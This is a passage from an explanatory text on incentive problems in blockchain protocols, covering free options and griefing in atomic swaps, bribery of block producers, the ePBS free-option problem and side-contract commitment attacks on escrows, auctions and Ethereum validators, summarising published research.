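3. Alice claims Bob's tokens by sending the secret to his contract, which makes it public.
4. Bob reads the secret and uses it to claim Alice's dollars.

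Bob's contract has to expire first because, as in the timelock protocol, someone needs time to carry a message from one ledger to the other. The 24-hour gap gives Bob time to notice the secret and use it. Without the gap, Alice could reveal the secret just before both contracts expired, take Bob's tokens, and get her dollars refunded.

Alice also has to send the secret before Bob's deadline. If she sends it later, he may already have taken his refund, and he can then use the secret to take the dollars as well.

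Each side has one chance to walk away and leave the other waiting for a refund. After step 1, Bob can do nothing, and Alice must wait 48 hours for hers. After step 2, Alice can withhold the secret, and Bob must wait 24 hours for his. Her own dollars then stay locked for longer than his tokens, but by her choice. Once she has revealed the secret, Bob would only hurt himself by quitting.

Everyone who quits or waits gets their own assets back, so the swap is still atomic. The party left waiting loses only the time its assets were locked. In *Grief-free Atomic Swaps*, Nadahalli, Khabbazian and Wattenhofer measure this griefing cost as the amount locked multiplied by the lock time and an agreed interest rate. At 5 per cent a year, locking $10,000 for 48 hours costs Alice $2.74, and locking the same amount for 24 hours costs Bob $1.37. These costs are small, but the paper deliberately leaves out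 changes in token prices, which matter far more.

### What the option is worth

Suppose Bob's tokens gain 5 per cent while Alice is deciding. She reveals the secret and gets $10,500 worth of tokens for $10,000. If the tokens lose 5 per cent instead, she lets the swap lapse and can buy the same tokens elsewhere for $9,500. Bob, who thought he had sold at $10,000, bears the loss.

Han and colleagues point out that Alice has an American call option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price at any time up to a deadline. Traders pay a premium for such a right, but Alice gets it for free.

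A short formula gives a good estimate when the agreed price equals the market price, as it does here:

option value ≈ 0.4 × value of the asset × volatility × √time

Volatility is the standard deviation of the price change over a year, as a fraction of the price, and time is in years. Over a day, the price is about as likely to rise as to fall, and the option holder gains from a rise but loses nothing from a fall. If price changes follow a bell curve, the holder's average gain, counting every fall as zero, is 1/√(2π) of a standard deviation, or about 0.4 of one. The formula uses the square root of time because rises and falls partly cancel out, so the price spreads only twice as far in four days as in one.

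With volatility of 70 per cent a year, Alice's 24-hour option is worth 0.4 × $10,000 × 0.7 × √(1/365), or about $147. That is more than a hundred times the interest Bob loses over the same period.

Han and colleagues estimated the missing premium from daily prices for eight pairs of cryptocurrencies from May 2018 to May 2019. They used the Cox–Ross–Rubinstein model, which builds a tree of possible future prices and works back from the last branches to the present. For a one-day option, the missing premium was between 1 and 2.3 per cent of the asset's value, though they give 2 to 3 per cent in their abstract. For stock indices and ordinary currencies, it was about 0.3 per cent. By the short formula, 1 to 2.3 per cent corresponds to volatility between 48 and 110 per cent a year, so the two methods roughly agree.

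They also report a cruder measure of total unfairness, which adds the roughly 1 per cent Alice gains on average from price rises to the roughly 1 per cent she avoids losing from price falls. This sum overstates the unfairness. Alice would also have kept the gains under a binding swap, so her power to quit is worth only the losses it lets her avoid.

Bob can't fully protect himself by asking for a better exchange rate, because Alice pays that rate only if she completes the swap. A worse rate for her makes her option less valuable, but never worth less than zero, because she can decline to use it. It therefore makes sense for Bob to lock his tokens only if he has another reason to want the trade, such as avoiding a large fee elsewhere, that is worth more to him than the option he gives away.

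Bob also has a free option until he locks his tokens. If they rise in price while Alice's dollars are locked, he can back out. His option is weaker than Alice's because if the tokens fall and he wants to complete the sale at the old price, she can still back out. Xue and Herlihy call a party who quits partway a "sore loser", and they note that volatile prices can give both sides a reason to go as slowly as the protocol allows.

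Cutting Alice's 24 hours to one hour reduces the value of her option only about fivefold, from $147 to about $30. The usual deadlines could be shortened somewhat, since most ledgers confirm a transaction within an hour and a program can respond much faster than a person. But as with the timelock protocol, a short deadline leaves less margin for a congested ledger or an attack on the network. If the assets can be divided, splitting the trade into many tiny swaps, like the sale divided into ten contracts, also reduces the risk.

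### Who waits longest in a larger swap

Swaps can involve a ring of parties, each of whom gives an asset to the next. Suppose Alice is giving to Bob, Bob to Carol, Carol to Dave, and Dave to Alice. They lock their assets in that order, all with the hash of Alice's secret. Alice then claims Dave's asset, which reveals the secret to Dave, who uses it to claim Carol's, and so on back around the ring.

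Like the timelock protocol, Xue and Herlihy's swaps allow a fixed interval for each step, and they suggest something on the order of 12 hours. In their two-party timetable, Alice's contract expires after three intervals and Bob's after two. Extending the same rule to four parties gives these times:

| Party | Locks its asset by | Its contract expires | Longest wait for a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
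| Alice (holds the secret) | Start | Hour 84 | 84 hours |
| Bob | Hour 12 | Hour 72 | 60 hours |
| Carol | Hour 24 | Hour 60 | 36 hours |
| Dave | Hour 36 | Hour 48 | 12 hours |

With *n* parties, the first to lock may wait 2*n* − 1 intervals, which is nine and a half days for a ring of ten. The last to lock waits at most one interval. Everyone's longest waits add up to *n*² intervals, so doubling the number of parties roughly quadruples the total time their assets can sit idle.

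Alice waits longest, but she also holds the secret. Bob is arguably worse off, because his asset may be locked for 60 hours and Carol, Dave or Alice can each ruin the swap for him by doing nothing. The larger ring also makes Alice's option more valuable. The parties agreed on prices at the start and she can wait until hour 48 to decide, so by the short formula an option on a $10,000 asset is worth $207. With two parties and the same interval, she must decide by hour 24.

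### Making the quitter pay

The remedy from ordinary finance is to charge a premium. Han and colleagues propose two versions, and in both, Alice locks extra money on Bob's ledger. In the version for people who want an option, Bob keeps the premium whether or not Alice completes the swap. In the version for people who just want to exchange currencies, Alice gets the premium back if she completes the swap, and Bob gets it if she lets his contract lapse.

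A refundable deposit has to be much larger than a fee. A $147 fee that Bob always keeps pays him fairly for the option, but a refundable deposit of the same size doesn't, because Alice will still quit whenever Bob's tokens have fallen in value by more than $147. With volatility of 70 per cent, this happens about a third of the time, and Bob still loses about $84 on average. To reduce the chance of her quitting to 1 per cent, Alice would have to deposit about $850.

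Even the $850 figure is based on the assumption that prices follow a bell curve, which would make a one-day move of 15 per cent extremely rare at this volatility. In the year that Han and colleagues studied, the largest daily moves ranged from 8 to 25 per cent, depending on the pair. A refundable deposit therefore gives Bob only partial protection against losses.

Alice's premium also protects only Bob. If Bob never locks his tokens, Alice has to wait to get her dollars and her premium back, and she receives no compensation for the delay.

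#### Hedged swaps

Xue and Herlihy's hedged swap makes both sides put up a premium. Suppose each should receive $100 if the other leaves them waiting. With intervals of 12 hours, the steps are:

1. By hour 12, Alice deposits a premium of $200 on Bob's ledger.
2. By hour 24, Bob deposits a premium of $100 on Alice's ledger.
3. By hour 36, Alice locks her dollars.
4. By hour 48, Bob locks his tokens.
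5. By hour 60, Alice reveals the secret, claims the tokens and gets her premium back.
6. By hour 72, Bob claims the dollars and gets his premium back.

Alice has to deposit twice as much as Bob because a contract on one ledger can't read the other. If nobody claims Alice's dollars, the contract on her ledger can't determine whether Bob failed to lock his tokens or Alice refused to reveal the secret, so it pays her Bob's $100 in either case. That is the right result if Bob is at fault. When Alice is at fault, Bob loses $100 on her ledger but collects her $200 deposit on his own, which leaves him $100 ahead.

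This compensates either party whose main asset gets stuck, but now the premiums can get stuck too. After step 1, Bob can leave, and Alice may have to wait until hour 48 to get her $200 back, with no compensation. The procedure also takes up to 72 hours instead of 36, and premiums stay locked for most of that time.

Xue and Herlihy keep the first exposure small by protecting large premiums with smaller ones. If each premium is a hundredth of what it protects, a $1,000,000 swap needs premiums of $10,000, which need premiums of $100, which need premiums of $1. However, each extra layer adds two deposits and gives prices more time to move before anyone trades.

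#### Putting premium and principal in together

Nadahalli and colleagues dispute Xue and Herlihy's view that some griefing is unavoidable. Their Grief-free Swap makes use of the fact that two people can act at the same moment if they are on the same ledger. On Bitcoin, for example, one transaction can take money from both Alice and Bob, and it is valid only if both have signed it. *4-Swap* sets out the resulting five transactions:

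1. Alice locks her premium on Bob's ledger.
2. Alice and Bob jointly sign a transaction on Alice's ledger that locks her dollars together with Bob's premium.
3. Bob locks his tokens, and his contract now also holds Alice's premium.
4. Alice reveals the secret and collects Bob's tokens and her own premium.
5. Bob uses the secret to collect Alice's dollars and his own premium.

The joint transaction locks Bob's premium together with Alice's dollars, so his premium is never locked by itself. Alice still locks her premium first, but if Bob then refuses to sign the joint transaction, she can take it back at once by revealing the secret. This is safe because no other money depends on the secret yet. After the joint transaction, Bob could use the revealed secret to take her dollars.

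*4-Swap* reduces the number of transactions to four, the same as in Nolan's original swap, by combining premium and principal in a single transaction on each ledger. By the same count, a hedged swap takes six. Nadahalli and colleagues count eight because they treat the return of each premium as a separate transaction. *4-Swap* also adds a timelock on the first ledger so that a party can get an early refund. Like the earlier designs, it requires each party to own some tokens on the other's ledger before the swap begins, which could be awkward for someone buying a currency for the first time.

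"Grief-free" is a slightly misleading name for these designs, because assets can still sit locked after somebody quits. The owner is paid a premium for the wait. Nadahalli and colleagues base the premium on interest, which for Bob's 24 hours would be $1.37 at 5 per cent a year. Alice would rather forfeit that than lose $500 on the tokens. *4-Swap* assumes that a party would always lose more by giving up the premium than they could gain from the exchange, so its proof that rational parties complete the swap doesn't cover price moves large enough to break that assumption.

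### Bribing the people who produce blocks

All of these designs rely on deadlines, which protect Bob only if his claim gets onto the ledger in time. Whoever produces a block (a miner on Bitcoin, a validator on Ethereum) decides which waiting transactions to include.

Suppose both sides have locked their assets and Alice sends the secret to claim Bob's tokens. While her claim is still pending, Bob can read the secret from it and use it to take her dollars. He can also pay block producers to leave out her claim until his deadline passes, then take his refund and end up with both assets. Alice can do the same to Bob one step later. The victim of a successful bribe loses the assets they locked, whereas a victim of griefing only loses time and misses a price.

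*4-Swap* describes MAD-HTLC, a defence that Itay Tsabary and colleagues proposed in 2021. The depositor locks extra collateral and can take a refund only by revealing a second secret. Anyone who knows both secrets can take everything in the contract. If a depositor tries to get a refund after the other side has revealed the first secret, the block producers learn both, and they can earn more by seizing the money than by accepting the bribe.

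This invites a "reverse" bribe, in which block producers offer one party a share of the money for breaking the rules. Later designs destroy part of whatever the producers seize, leaving less to share. The table follows the comparison in *4-Swap*, where no design deals with every problem.

| Design | Transactions | What can get stuck without compensation | Protection against bribed block producers |
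|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan's swap | 4 | Either principal | None |
| Hedged swap | 6 | Either premium | None |
| Grief-free Swap | 5 | Nothing, if Alice withdraws her premium promptly | None |
| Rapidash (2022) | 6 | A principal | Ordinary and reverse bribes |
| *4-Swap* | 4 | Nothing | Ordinary bribes only |

### An option that lasts eight seconds

A free option can matter even when it lasts only seconds. Ethereum adds a block of transactions to its ledger about every 12 seconds. The network picks a validator to propose each block, and about 90 per cent of the time this proposer sells the right to fill the block to a specialised firm called a builder. Builders pay for this right because they can profit from choosing and ordering the transactions. Both sides currently rely on a trusted go-between called a relay, which publishes the block as soon as the proposer has signed for it.

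A planned change called enshrined proposer–builder separation (ePBS) would make the relay unnecessary. The builder signs a bid that contains the hash of its block, the proposer publishes the bid, and the builder reveals the contents a few seconds later. *EIP-7732* (D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues, 2024), the specification for the change, protects the proposer by making the builder pay its bid even if it never reveals the block, provided enough validators saw the proposer's part on time.

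The bid is then a sunk cost, and the builder can still decide whether it wants the block. Mazorra, Öz and colleagues (2025), in *The Free Option Problem of ePBS*, compare this to a casino where a player can cancel a roulette spin after seeing the result. A builder can include its own purchase of tokens on an Ethereum exchange, then watch their price on an outside exchange such as Binance. If the price drops, the builder withholds the block, and neither its purchase nor anyone else's transactions in that block go through.

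In the design studied, the builder had to deliver the transactions within 4 seconds but had 10 seconds to deliver "blobs", which are large packages of data for other networks that rely on Ethereum. Blobs take about 2 seconds to spread, so a builder could hold one back for about 8 seconds and cancel the whole block by not releasing it.

The short formula gives a value of about $141 for an eight-second option on a $1 million purchase at 70 per cent volatility. But unlike Alice, the builder can also choose how much to buy. Mazorra and colleagues calculate the best amount for a common type of exchange, whose price rises as people buy. Let *σ* be the volatility over the window and *L* the value of the tokens the exchange holds. If the exchange's price starts equal to the outside price and the block earns the builder nothing else, the builder's best purchase is about 0.61*σL*. This pushes the exchange's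 price above the outside price by 1.22*σ*.

The size of the purchase and the average gain on each dollar both grow in proportion to *σ*, so the option's total value grows with the square of *σ*. The outside price has to rise by 0.61 standard deviations for the builder to break even, so in this simple case it would withhold almost three blocks out of four. Real builders are much less willing to withhold a block because they would also lose the fees from other people's transactions in it.

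#### How often it would have paid to withhold

Mazorra and colleagues estimated how often withholding would have been profitable. They collected about 1.88 million blocks from 1 January 2024 to 8 March 2025 in which large traders had exploited price gaps between Ethereum exchanges and outside ones. Using Binance prices, they recalculated what each block was worth to its builder eight seconds later. One block built by Titan was worth 0.058 ether (Ethereum's currency) at the start, became unprofitable after about three and a half seconds, and would have lost its builder 0.064 ether after eight seconds.

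Withholding would have been profitable in 0.82 per cent of the blocks. On most days the share was small, but it reached 6.1 per cent on 4 March 2025. The option's value was even more concentrated, totalling 0.84 ether on the median day and more than 40 ether on each of four turbulent days. On one of these, 5 August 2024, seven blocks accounted for over half the total. Ethereum traders would therefore face missing blocks mostly when prices are moving fastest and a delay hurts them most.

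The builders didn't have the option to withhold these blocks. This probably biases the estimate downward, because builders with that option would have made larger and riskier purchases. The estimate may also be biased upward, because some traders' own sales on Binance moved the price against them, which seems to explain a cluster of very valuable options on 3 February 2025.

The rate also varied widely among builders. It was 0.66 per cent for Titan and 0.75 per cent for beaverbuild, the two largest, whose blocks carry plenty of business besides price gaps. It was 23 per cent for a tiny builder called gigabuilder, which earned about 85 per cent of its block value from price gaps. Withholding one block also makes withholding the next less likely, because the waiting transactions and their fees carry over. This would reduce the rate for the next block from 0.82 to about 0.3 per cent.

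#### Shorter windows and penalties

Shortening the window from eight seconds to six would cut the average rate by more than 33 per cent, shortening it to four by over 50 per cent, and to two by over 77 per cent. A fine of 0.075 ether for each withheld block would cut the rate by about 75 per cent, and a fine of 0.5 ether by 87 per cent.

On the worst days, these remedies do different things, as the figures for 5 August 2024 show:

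| Rule | Blocks worth withholding | Total value of the option (ether) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-second window, no fine | 3.8% | 48.2 |
| Four-second window | 2.1% | 11.6 |
| Two-second window | 0.8% | 2.8 |
| Eight-second window, fine of 0.075 ether | 1.6% | 38.1 |
| Eight-second window, fine of 0.5 ether | 0.3% | 22.3 |

The larger fine prevents more withholding than the two-second window does, but it still leaves almost half the money to be made from withholding, because a few options are worth far more than the fine. Alice's refundable deposit had the same weakness. A shorter window lowers the value of even the most valuable options, but it would give the network less time to process transactions and spread blobs, and extra time for this is one of the main reasons for the change. With fines, new builders would need more capital, and honest builders would sometimes pay for a technical fault.

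In *Dynamic Penalties for ePBS*, Mazorra proposes a fine that would rise by 0.02 ether after each missing block and fall by 0.0001 ether after each delivered one, so it would hold steady if one block in 201 went missing. In a test on the same historical data, a rule with roughly these settings reduced the rate to 0.3 per cent, with an average fine of 0.03 ether and a maximum of 0.47. Mazorra concedes that withholding would still pay in the most extreme cases.

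Ethereum's developers had this proposal on the agenda of *EIP-7732 Breakout Room Call #28, December 5, 2025* (2025). A year later, the specification acknowledges the free option and mentions variable penalties as a suggestion, but doesn't include any. Its deadlines differ from those in the study. Builders must now deliver the transactions by the sixth second, and a committee votes at the ninth on whether the blobs have arrived. If blobs still take two seconds to spread, the window is about seven seconds. It could be longer in practice, because Mazorra and colleagues expect builders to be able to send most of a blob early and keep back a small piece that spreads in under half a second.

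mike (2026), in *ePBS, distilled*, calls the free option the main problem with the current design. Developers of Ethereum's software hope to contain it with automatic cut-offs and lists of builders to refuse. But a builder can have an honest reason to withhold a block. If the proposer published late and few validators have voted for its part, the builder may reveal its transactions and then see the network drop the block. A list that punishes every missing block would also punish builders for this kind of caution.

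The change is not yet in force. It is part of Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade, which went live on the Sepolia test network on 6 October 2026, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026). The foundation then postponed the next test, on the Hoodi network, four days before it was due. In late November, EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reported that developers had rescheduled that test for 15 December but had not set a date for Ethereum itself.

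## Threats enforced by smart contracts

An atomic swap works because both assets are digital, so programs can hold and move them. If Alice is buying a bicycle from Bob, a program can hold her money, but it can't hold the bicycle or check that it arrived. Some escrow programs deal with this by destroying both sides' money if they disagree about the delivery. *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* (Goharshady, 2021) shows that a seller can turn this penalty into a threat against the buyer.

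### An escrow that burns the deposits

BitHalo, launched in 2014, was the first strictly two-party escrow of this kind. To buy a bicycle from Bob at price *x*, Alice deposits 2*x* and Bob deposits *x*. Bob has a fixed time to deliver the bicycle, and then each of them tells the program whether it arrived. If both say it did, the program pays Bob 2*x* and returns *x* to Alice. If both say it didn't, they get their deposits back. If they disagree, the program burns all the money, so nobody can ever recover it.

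The table shows what each gains or loses if the price is 100, leaving out the value of the bicycle. Alice's result comes first.

| | Bob declares "not delivered" | Bob declares "delivered" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice declares "not delivered" | 0, 0 | −200, −100 |
| Alice declares "delivered" | −200, −100 | −100, +100 |

The usual argument for this design is that Alice and Bob both know whether the bicycle arrived, so each can expect the other to tell the truth. If Bob hasn't delivered it and expects Alice to say so, he gets 0 by agreeing with her and loses 100 by lying. Goharshady found this argument in blog posts and white papers but found no formal peer-reviewed analysis of it.

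The argument assumes that Alice and Bob make their declarations at the same time. On a blockchain, one declaration arrives first and the other party can read it before responding. Suppose Bob keeps the bicycle and declares "delivered" as soon as the program allows. Alice then loses 200 if she tells the truth and 100 if she confirms his lie (in general, 2*x* and *x*). She does better by confirming the lie, so Bob gets 100 without delivering the bicycle.

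Alice can also do this to Bob. If the bicycle arrives and she quickly declares "not delivered", Bob has lost the bicycle whatever he says. He can agree and get his deposit back, or tell the truth and lose that too. Whoever declares first therefore has the advantage, and that may be whoever pays a higher fee to get into the next block.

### Why hiding the declarations fails

Bob can still threaten Alice if they both make hash commitments and reveal their declarations only after both hashes are on the ledger. Hash commitments work in a sealed-bid auction because bidders want to keep their bids secret, but Bob wants Alice to know what he has declared. He can send her his declaration, along with the random digits he hashed with it. When his hash appears on the ledger, she can check it against what he sent, and she then faces the same choice as before.

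The escrow could discourage such notes by giving all the money to Alice if she reveals Bob's digits before he does. But Bob can prove what he declared without telling her the digits. He puts 1,000 (ten times the price) into a second contract, which he programs to return the money only if he later shows that the declaration behind his hash was "delivered". Alice can read this contract, and she concludes that he must have declared "delivered", because otherwise he would lose 1,000.

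This deposit works like the bet in Schelling's house example. If Bob does what he said he would do, he loses only the use of his money while it is locked.

### The impossibility theorem

Goharshady extends the attack to every two-party escrow for physical goods that meets six conditions, which the paper calls axioms:

- *Phases*: the parties set up the contract, Bob has time to deliver, and then both interact with the contract, which pays out or burns the money.
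- *Liveness*: no rational party leaves before the process is over.
- *Termination*: the contract ends by a fixed date.
- *Agreement*: if both say the goods arrived, Alice pays Bob *x*. If both say they didn't, no money changes hands.
- *Incentives*: if they disagree, Alice loses more than *x*.
- *Boundedness*: neither party can gain or lose more than some fixed amount *m*.

The incentives axiom creates the weakness. It ensures that a buyer who falsely denies receiving the bicycle loses something, but it also means that Alice always loses more by disputing a false claim of delivery than by giving in to it. To make her give in, Bob only has to prove in advance that he will claim to have delivered.

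He does this with two extra contracts. The first contains a copy of the escrow's final phase and returns his deposit of 2*m* + 1 only if he acts in the copy as if he had delivered. The second holds another deposit of 4*m* + 3 until after the escrow ends, and pays it to Alice if she can show that he acted differently in the copy and in the real escrow. Changing his plan in the real escrow could gain him at most 2*m*, so it would never be worth losing either deposit.

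In the bicycle sale, *m* is 200, so Bob would have to lock up deposits of 401 and 803 to steal 100. He gets both deposits back afterwards, but he must have twelve times the price available, whereas against BitHalo's original design he only has to declare first.

The theorem covers only two-party escrows between rational parties. It also requires a blockchain with a Turing-complete programming language, one that can express any computation, because Bob's contracts have to simulate the escrow.

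### What could protect the buyer

Goharshady assumes that Bob records his commitment on the ledger before Alice can make one. Suppose Alice goes first and wants to commit to punishing Bob if he doesn't deliver the bicycle. She can't write this into a contract, because no contract can detect whether the bicycle arrived. She could commit to declaring "not delivered" whatever happens, but then Bob would never send it.

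Alice could also bind herself to declare "not delivered" if Bob declares first or creates a side contract. This would deter the threats her contract could detect, but Bob might find one it couldn't. The commitment would also leave Alice free to make the same threat against Bob. If both bind themselves before seeing the other's move, the escrow burns 300. Committing first therefore lets Alice extort Bob but doesn't make the sale safe.

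The attack also depends on Bob being confident that Alice will take the smaller loss. Suppose the bicycle costs him 60, so an honest sale earns him 40. If he cheats, he gains 100 when the buyer gives in and loses 100 when she tells the truth. If more than 30 per cent of buyers tell the truth regardless, cheating earns him less than 40 on average. So the escrow may work among people who hate being cheated, even though it fails among perfectly calculating ones. An AI agent that considers only its principal's money could be an easier victim than an angry person, unless it follows a policy of refusing threats and Bob knows this.

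A buyer who cares about her reputation has another reason to tell the truth. Telling the truth costs Alice an extra 100 today, but she comes out ahead if it prevents more than one later theft of 100. However, the ledger shows only that she and Bob disagreed, so future sellers can't tell whether she punished a cheat or tried to cheat an honest seller.

Goharshady accepts that a trusted third party would solve the problem. This could simply be a neighbour who opens Bob's package and tells Alice only whether the bicycle is inside. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) analyses an escrow that uses an arbiter only in disputes. Alice deposits 100 and Bob sends the bicycle. Alice can then accept the delivery, or dispute it and deposit another 100. If she disputes it, Bob can either give up or deposit 100 himself and let the arbiter award 200 to whichever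 of them seems honest.

Suppose the arbiter is wrong 10 per cent of the time and Bob hasn't sent the bicycle. If he fights the dispute, he loses 80 on average, so he would rather give up. Even if he has bound himself to fight, Alice loses only 20 on average by disputing, compared with 100 by accepting, so his threat fails. The same is true at any error rate below one half. The analysis treats the error rate as fixed, so it doesn't cover a seller who bribes the arbiter.

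### Contracts as cuts in a game tree

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) provides a general model of such threats. It represents a game as a tree in which each branching point belongs to one player and each endpoint lists what every player receives. Deploying a contract is an extra move before the game starts, in which a player cuts off some of its own branches. The player must leave at least one way to finish the game and make the same cuts at points it can't tell apart during play. Backward induction then solves a larger game that includes every possible set of cuts.

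Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate a cut with a two-player game. The first player owns a coin and can keep it or give it to the second player, who can set off a nuclear war in either case. Without contracts, the owner keeps the coin, because the second player would never carry out a threat of war. But the second player could first deploy a contract that starts the war automatically if the coin doesn't arrive. This cuts off the branch in which the second player accepts a refusal peacefully, so the owner hands over the coin.

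One contract produces a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the others respond. Adding a second contract produces a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader commits to a response to each strategy the follower might commit to.

In the example of the buyer and two suppliers, supplier C could get 95 from agent A by binding itself to accept nothing less. But suppose A has already deployed a contract that abandons the job if C binds itself to any price above 35. C would then get nothing by demanding 95, so it doesn't bind itself. A's contract was deployed first, but it responds to a contract that C might deploy later.

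In this model, deploying a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty one. These contracts commit a player to a strategy, unlike A's early payment to B, which commits an asset.

#### Why the order matters with three players

The order of the contracts can also determine whether a third party is able to help a victim. The numbers below fit an example by Landis and Schwartzbach, with names added. Ines moves first and goes left or right. If she goes left, Kira picks P or Q. If she goes right, Jon picks R or S.

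| Outcome | Who picks it | Ines gets | Jon gets | Kira gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Kira | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Q | Kira | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| R | Jon | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| S | Jon | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without contracts, Ines goes right and Jon picks R. But if Ines can deploy a contract before Jon does, she can threaten to go left unless he binds himself to S. If she went left, Kira would pick Q and Jon would get 1, so he binds himself to S and gets 2.

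Kira also suffers from this threat and would like to stop it. If she can deploy a contract before both of them, she binds herself to pick P if Ines threatens Jon. Jon would then get 3 by defying Ines, and Ines would get only 2, so Ines doesn't make the threat. If Kira has to wait until the other two have deployed their contracts, she can't help, because Jon knows that once he has refused and Ines is bound to go left, Kira does better by picking Q.

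Such threats are hard to work out in large games because the number of possible cuts grows exponentially with the size of the game. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for games with two contracts in which players can see every earlier move. They also prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, so nobody knows a fast method for it and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An agent therefore can't count on finding every threat others could make against it.

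### Games that contracts do not change

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when every player can deploy a contract, regardless of the order in which they deploy them. The coin game isn't resilient. A game is trivially resilient if its equilibrium without contracts is already every player's preferred outcome. The escrow with an arbiter is also resilient, even though the buyer and seller prefer different outcomes.

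A game that is resilient to threats when a given number of players can deploy contracts is provably also resilient when fewer can. A designer who has shown that a protocol is resilient when every player can deploy contracts therefore doesn't have to check the cases in which only some can. But the check is easy only for games with two players who can see each other's moves.

An escrow designed for digital goods fails the test. The seller publishes the hash of a file and later submits the file. If the buyer disputes the file, the program compares it with the hash. Suppose the file is worth 130 to the buyer, the price is 100, and the buyer has put up a deposit of 20. The seller threatens to submit a wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. The buyer complies because it would lose its deposit but still gain 130 − 100 − 20 = 10, which is better than no sale.

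The seller gets the same money whether or not the buyer disputes, so the proof assumes that a player who is otherwise indifferent prefers to hurt the other side. A deposit above 30 would stop this version of the threat, but Landis and Schwartzbach note that in the original design the seller can also submit garbage, which makes the threat work with any deposit.

The standard check of such a protocol assumes that the players can do only what its own program allows. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, argue that this gives false assurance because blockchain users can also deploy their own contracts. They describe ransomware, a program that keeps a victim's files encrypted unless the victim pays, as a familiar but narrower form of the problem.

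### Attacks on auctions and markets

Buyers can also use contracts to organise against a seller. In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) consider an auction of several identical items in which the highest bidders win and pay what they bid. Suppose there are two items and three bidders, who value an item at 30, 50 and 70 and know each other's values. The top two normally have to bid just over 30, so the auctioneer earns about 60.

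Now the bidder who values an item at 70 deploys a contract that bids two cents if both the others bind themselves to bid one cent, and otherwise bids just over 30 as usual. If they comply, the first bidder gets one item almost free and the other two have an equal chance of winning the second. The bidder who values an item at 50 expects to gain 25 from this lottery and only 20 from the normal auction, so it complies. The bidder who values an item at 30 would normally win nothing, so it complies too.

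The lowest bidder can also lead the attack by threatening to bid just over 50. This would shut out the middle bidder and force the top bidder to pay 50, so both prefer the lottery. The top bidder ends up worse off than in the normal auction.

| | Normal auction | Attack led by the top bidder | Attack led by the lowest bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder with value 30 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Bidder with value 50 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
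| Bidder with value 70 | 40 | 70 | 35 |
| Auctioneer | 60 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The attack works only if the bidders' values are fairly close together. If the lowest value were 20 instead of 30, the middle bidder would gain 30 in the normal auction and refuse the lottery. In larger auctions, the leader can persuade bidders with unusually high values to join by promising them free items. If values are random and evenly spread, the attack almost always works in a large auction with fewer than about 1.53 bidders per item. For some less even distributions, the limit approaches 1.69.

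Ethereum sells space in its blocks in a similar way. Users pay a base fee, which the network burns, and can add a tip for whoever produces the block. The attack would eliminate most of the tips, but it would require thousands of users to run compatible contracts and to have a good idea of how much the others value block space. Landis and Schwartzbach describe the weakness as theoretical.

#### One vendor against everybody else

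*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) describes an attack in which the leader takes everything. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit block producers can make by choosing and ordering transactions.) The paper compares successive block producers to popsicle vendors along a boardwalk. A buyer values a popsicle at 10, but its value falls by a tenth with each vendor the buyer passes. Without contracts, the first vendor can charge only 1, leaving the buyer with 9, because the second vendor would sell for nothing rather than lose the sale.

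Suppose the first vendor can deploy a contract before the others. The contract commits it to give popsicles away if any rival binds itself to a price below 10. If all the rivals charge 10, the first vendor also charges 10, unless the buyer binds itself to buy from the first vendor and make a side payment of 10, in which case the listed price is zero. The rivals and the buyer gain nothing whether or not they comply, so compliance is an equilibrium, and the first vendor gets the full 10.

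The attack's weakness is that only the leader has a strict incentive to comply. The leader could give the others one by offering the buyer a tiny discount and promising a small payment to one rival chosen at random, but this gets harder with many rivals. Landis and Schwartzbach believe that the attack isn't feasible today, partly because programs on most blockchains can use only a limited set of instructions.

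### Threats against Ethereum validators

Validators are a more practical target. After each Ethereum block, a committee of validators votes on which block is the latest. Part of each voter's reward depends on having its vote included in the next block, whose proposer chooses which votes to include. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas et al., 2024) shows how a proposer could exploit this.

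Suppose Mallory is due to propose the next block. She tells the voters to ignore the current block and vote for the one before it, and threatens to leave the vote of anyone who disobeys out of her block. If less than 40 per cent of the committee votes for the current block, she can replace it with her own and take its most profitable transactions. An obedient voter gets the part of its reward that depends on this vote if the attack succeeds, and a disobedient one never does. But if enough voters refuse, the attack fails and none of those who refused could have earned more by obeying.

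If Mallory will also propose a later block, she can make refusal less attractive by threatening to exclude disobedient voters from that block too. Each voter has a 1 in 32 chance of being on the relevant committee, so obeying now has a slightly higher expected reward than refusing, even if the first attack fails. Sarenche and colleagues prove that this second threat removes the equilibrium in which the voters defeat her.

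Mallory earns a reward for each correct vote she includes, so she would normally have no reason to carry out her threat. To make the threat credible, she could put collateral in a smart contract that burns it if she includes a disobedient vote. She might not need new money, because "restaking" services let validators pledge the same stake for several purposes. Sarenche and colleagues estimate that replacing one block would earn her an extra 0.071 ether on average (about €170 in October 2024), or 56 per cent more than the normal reward.

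In a longer version, she replaces several blocks in a row, but this isn't practical if enough voters coordinate against her. As a remedy, Sarenche and colleagues propose letting the next committee decide which votes arrived on time, so that no single proposer controls the reward. They estimate that a practical version of this remedy would make blocks about 14 per cent larger.

#### Bribes instead of threats

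In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) say that the voters in Mallory's scheme still have to trust her. They wrote contracts that avoid this by automatically paying validators who prove they did what the briber wanted. They published the code and measured its running costs at a few dollars per step.

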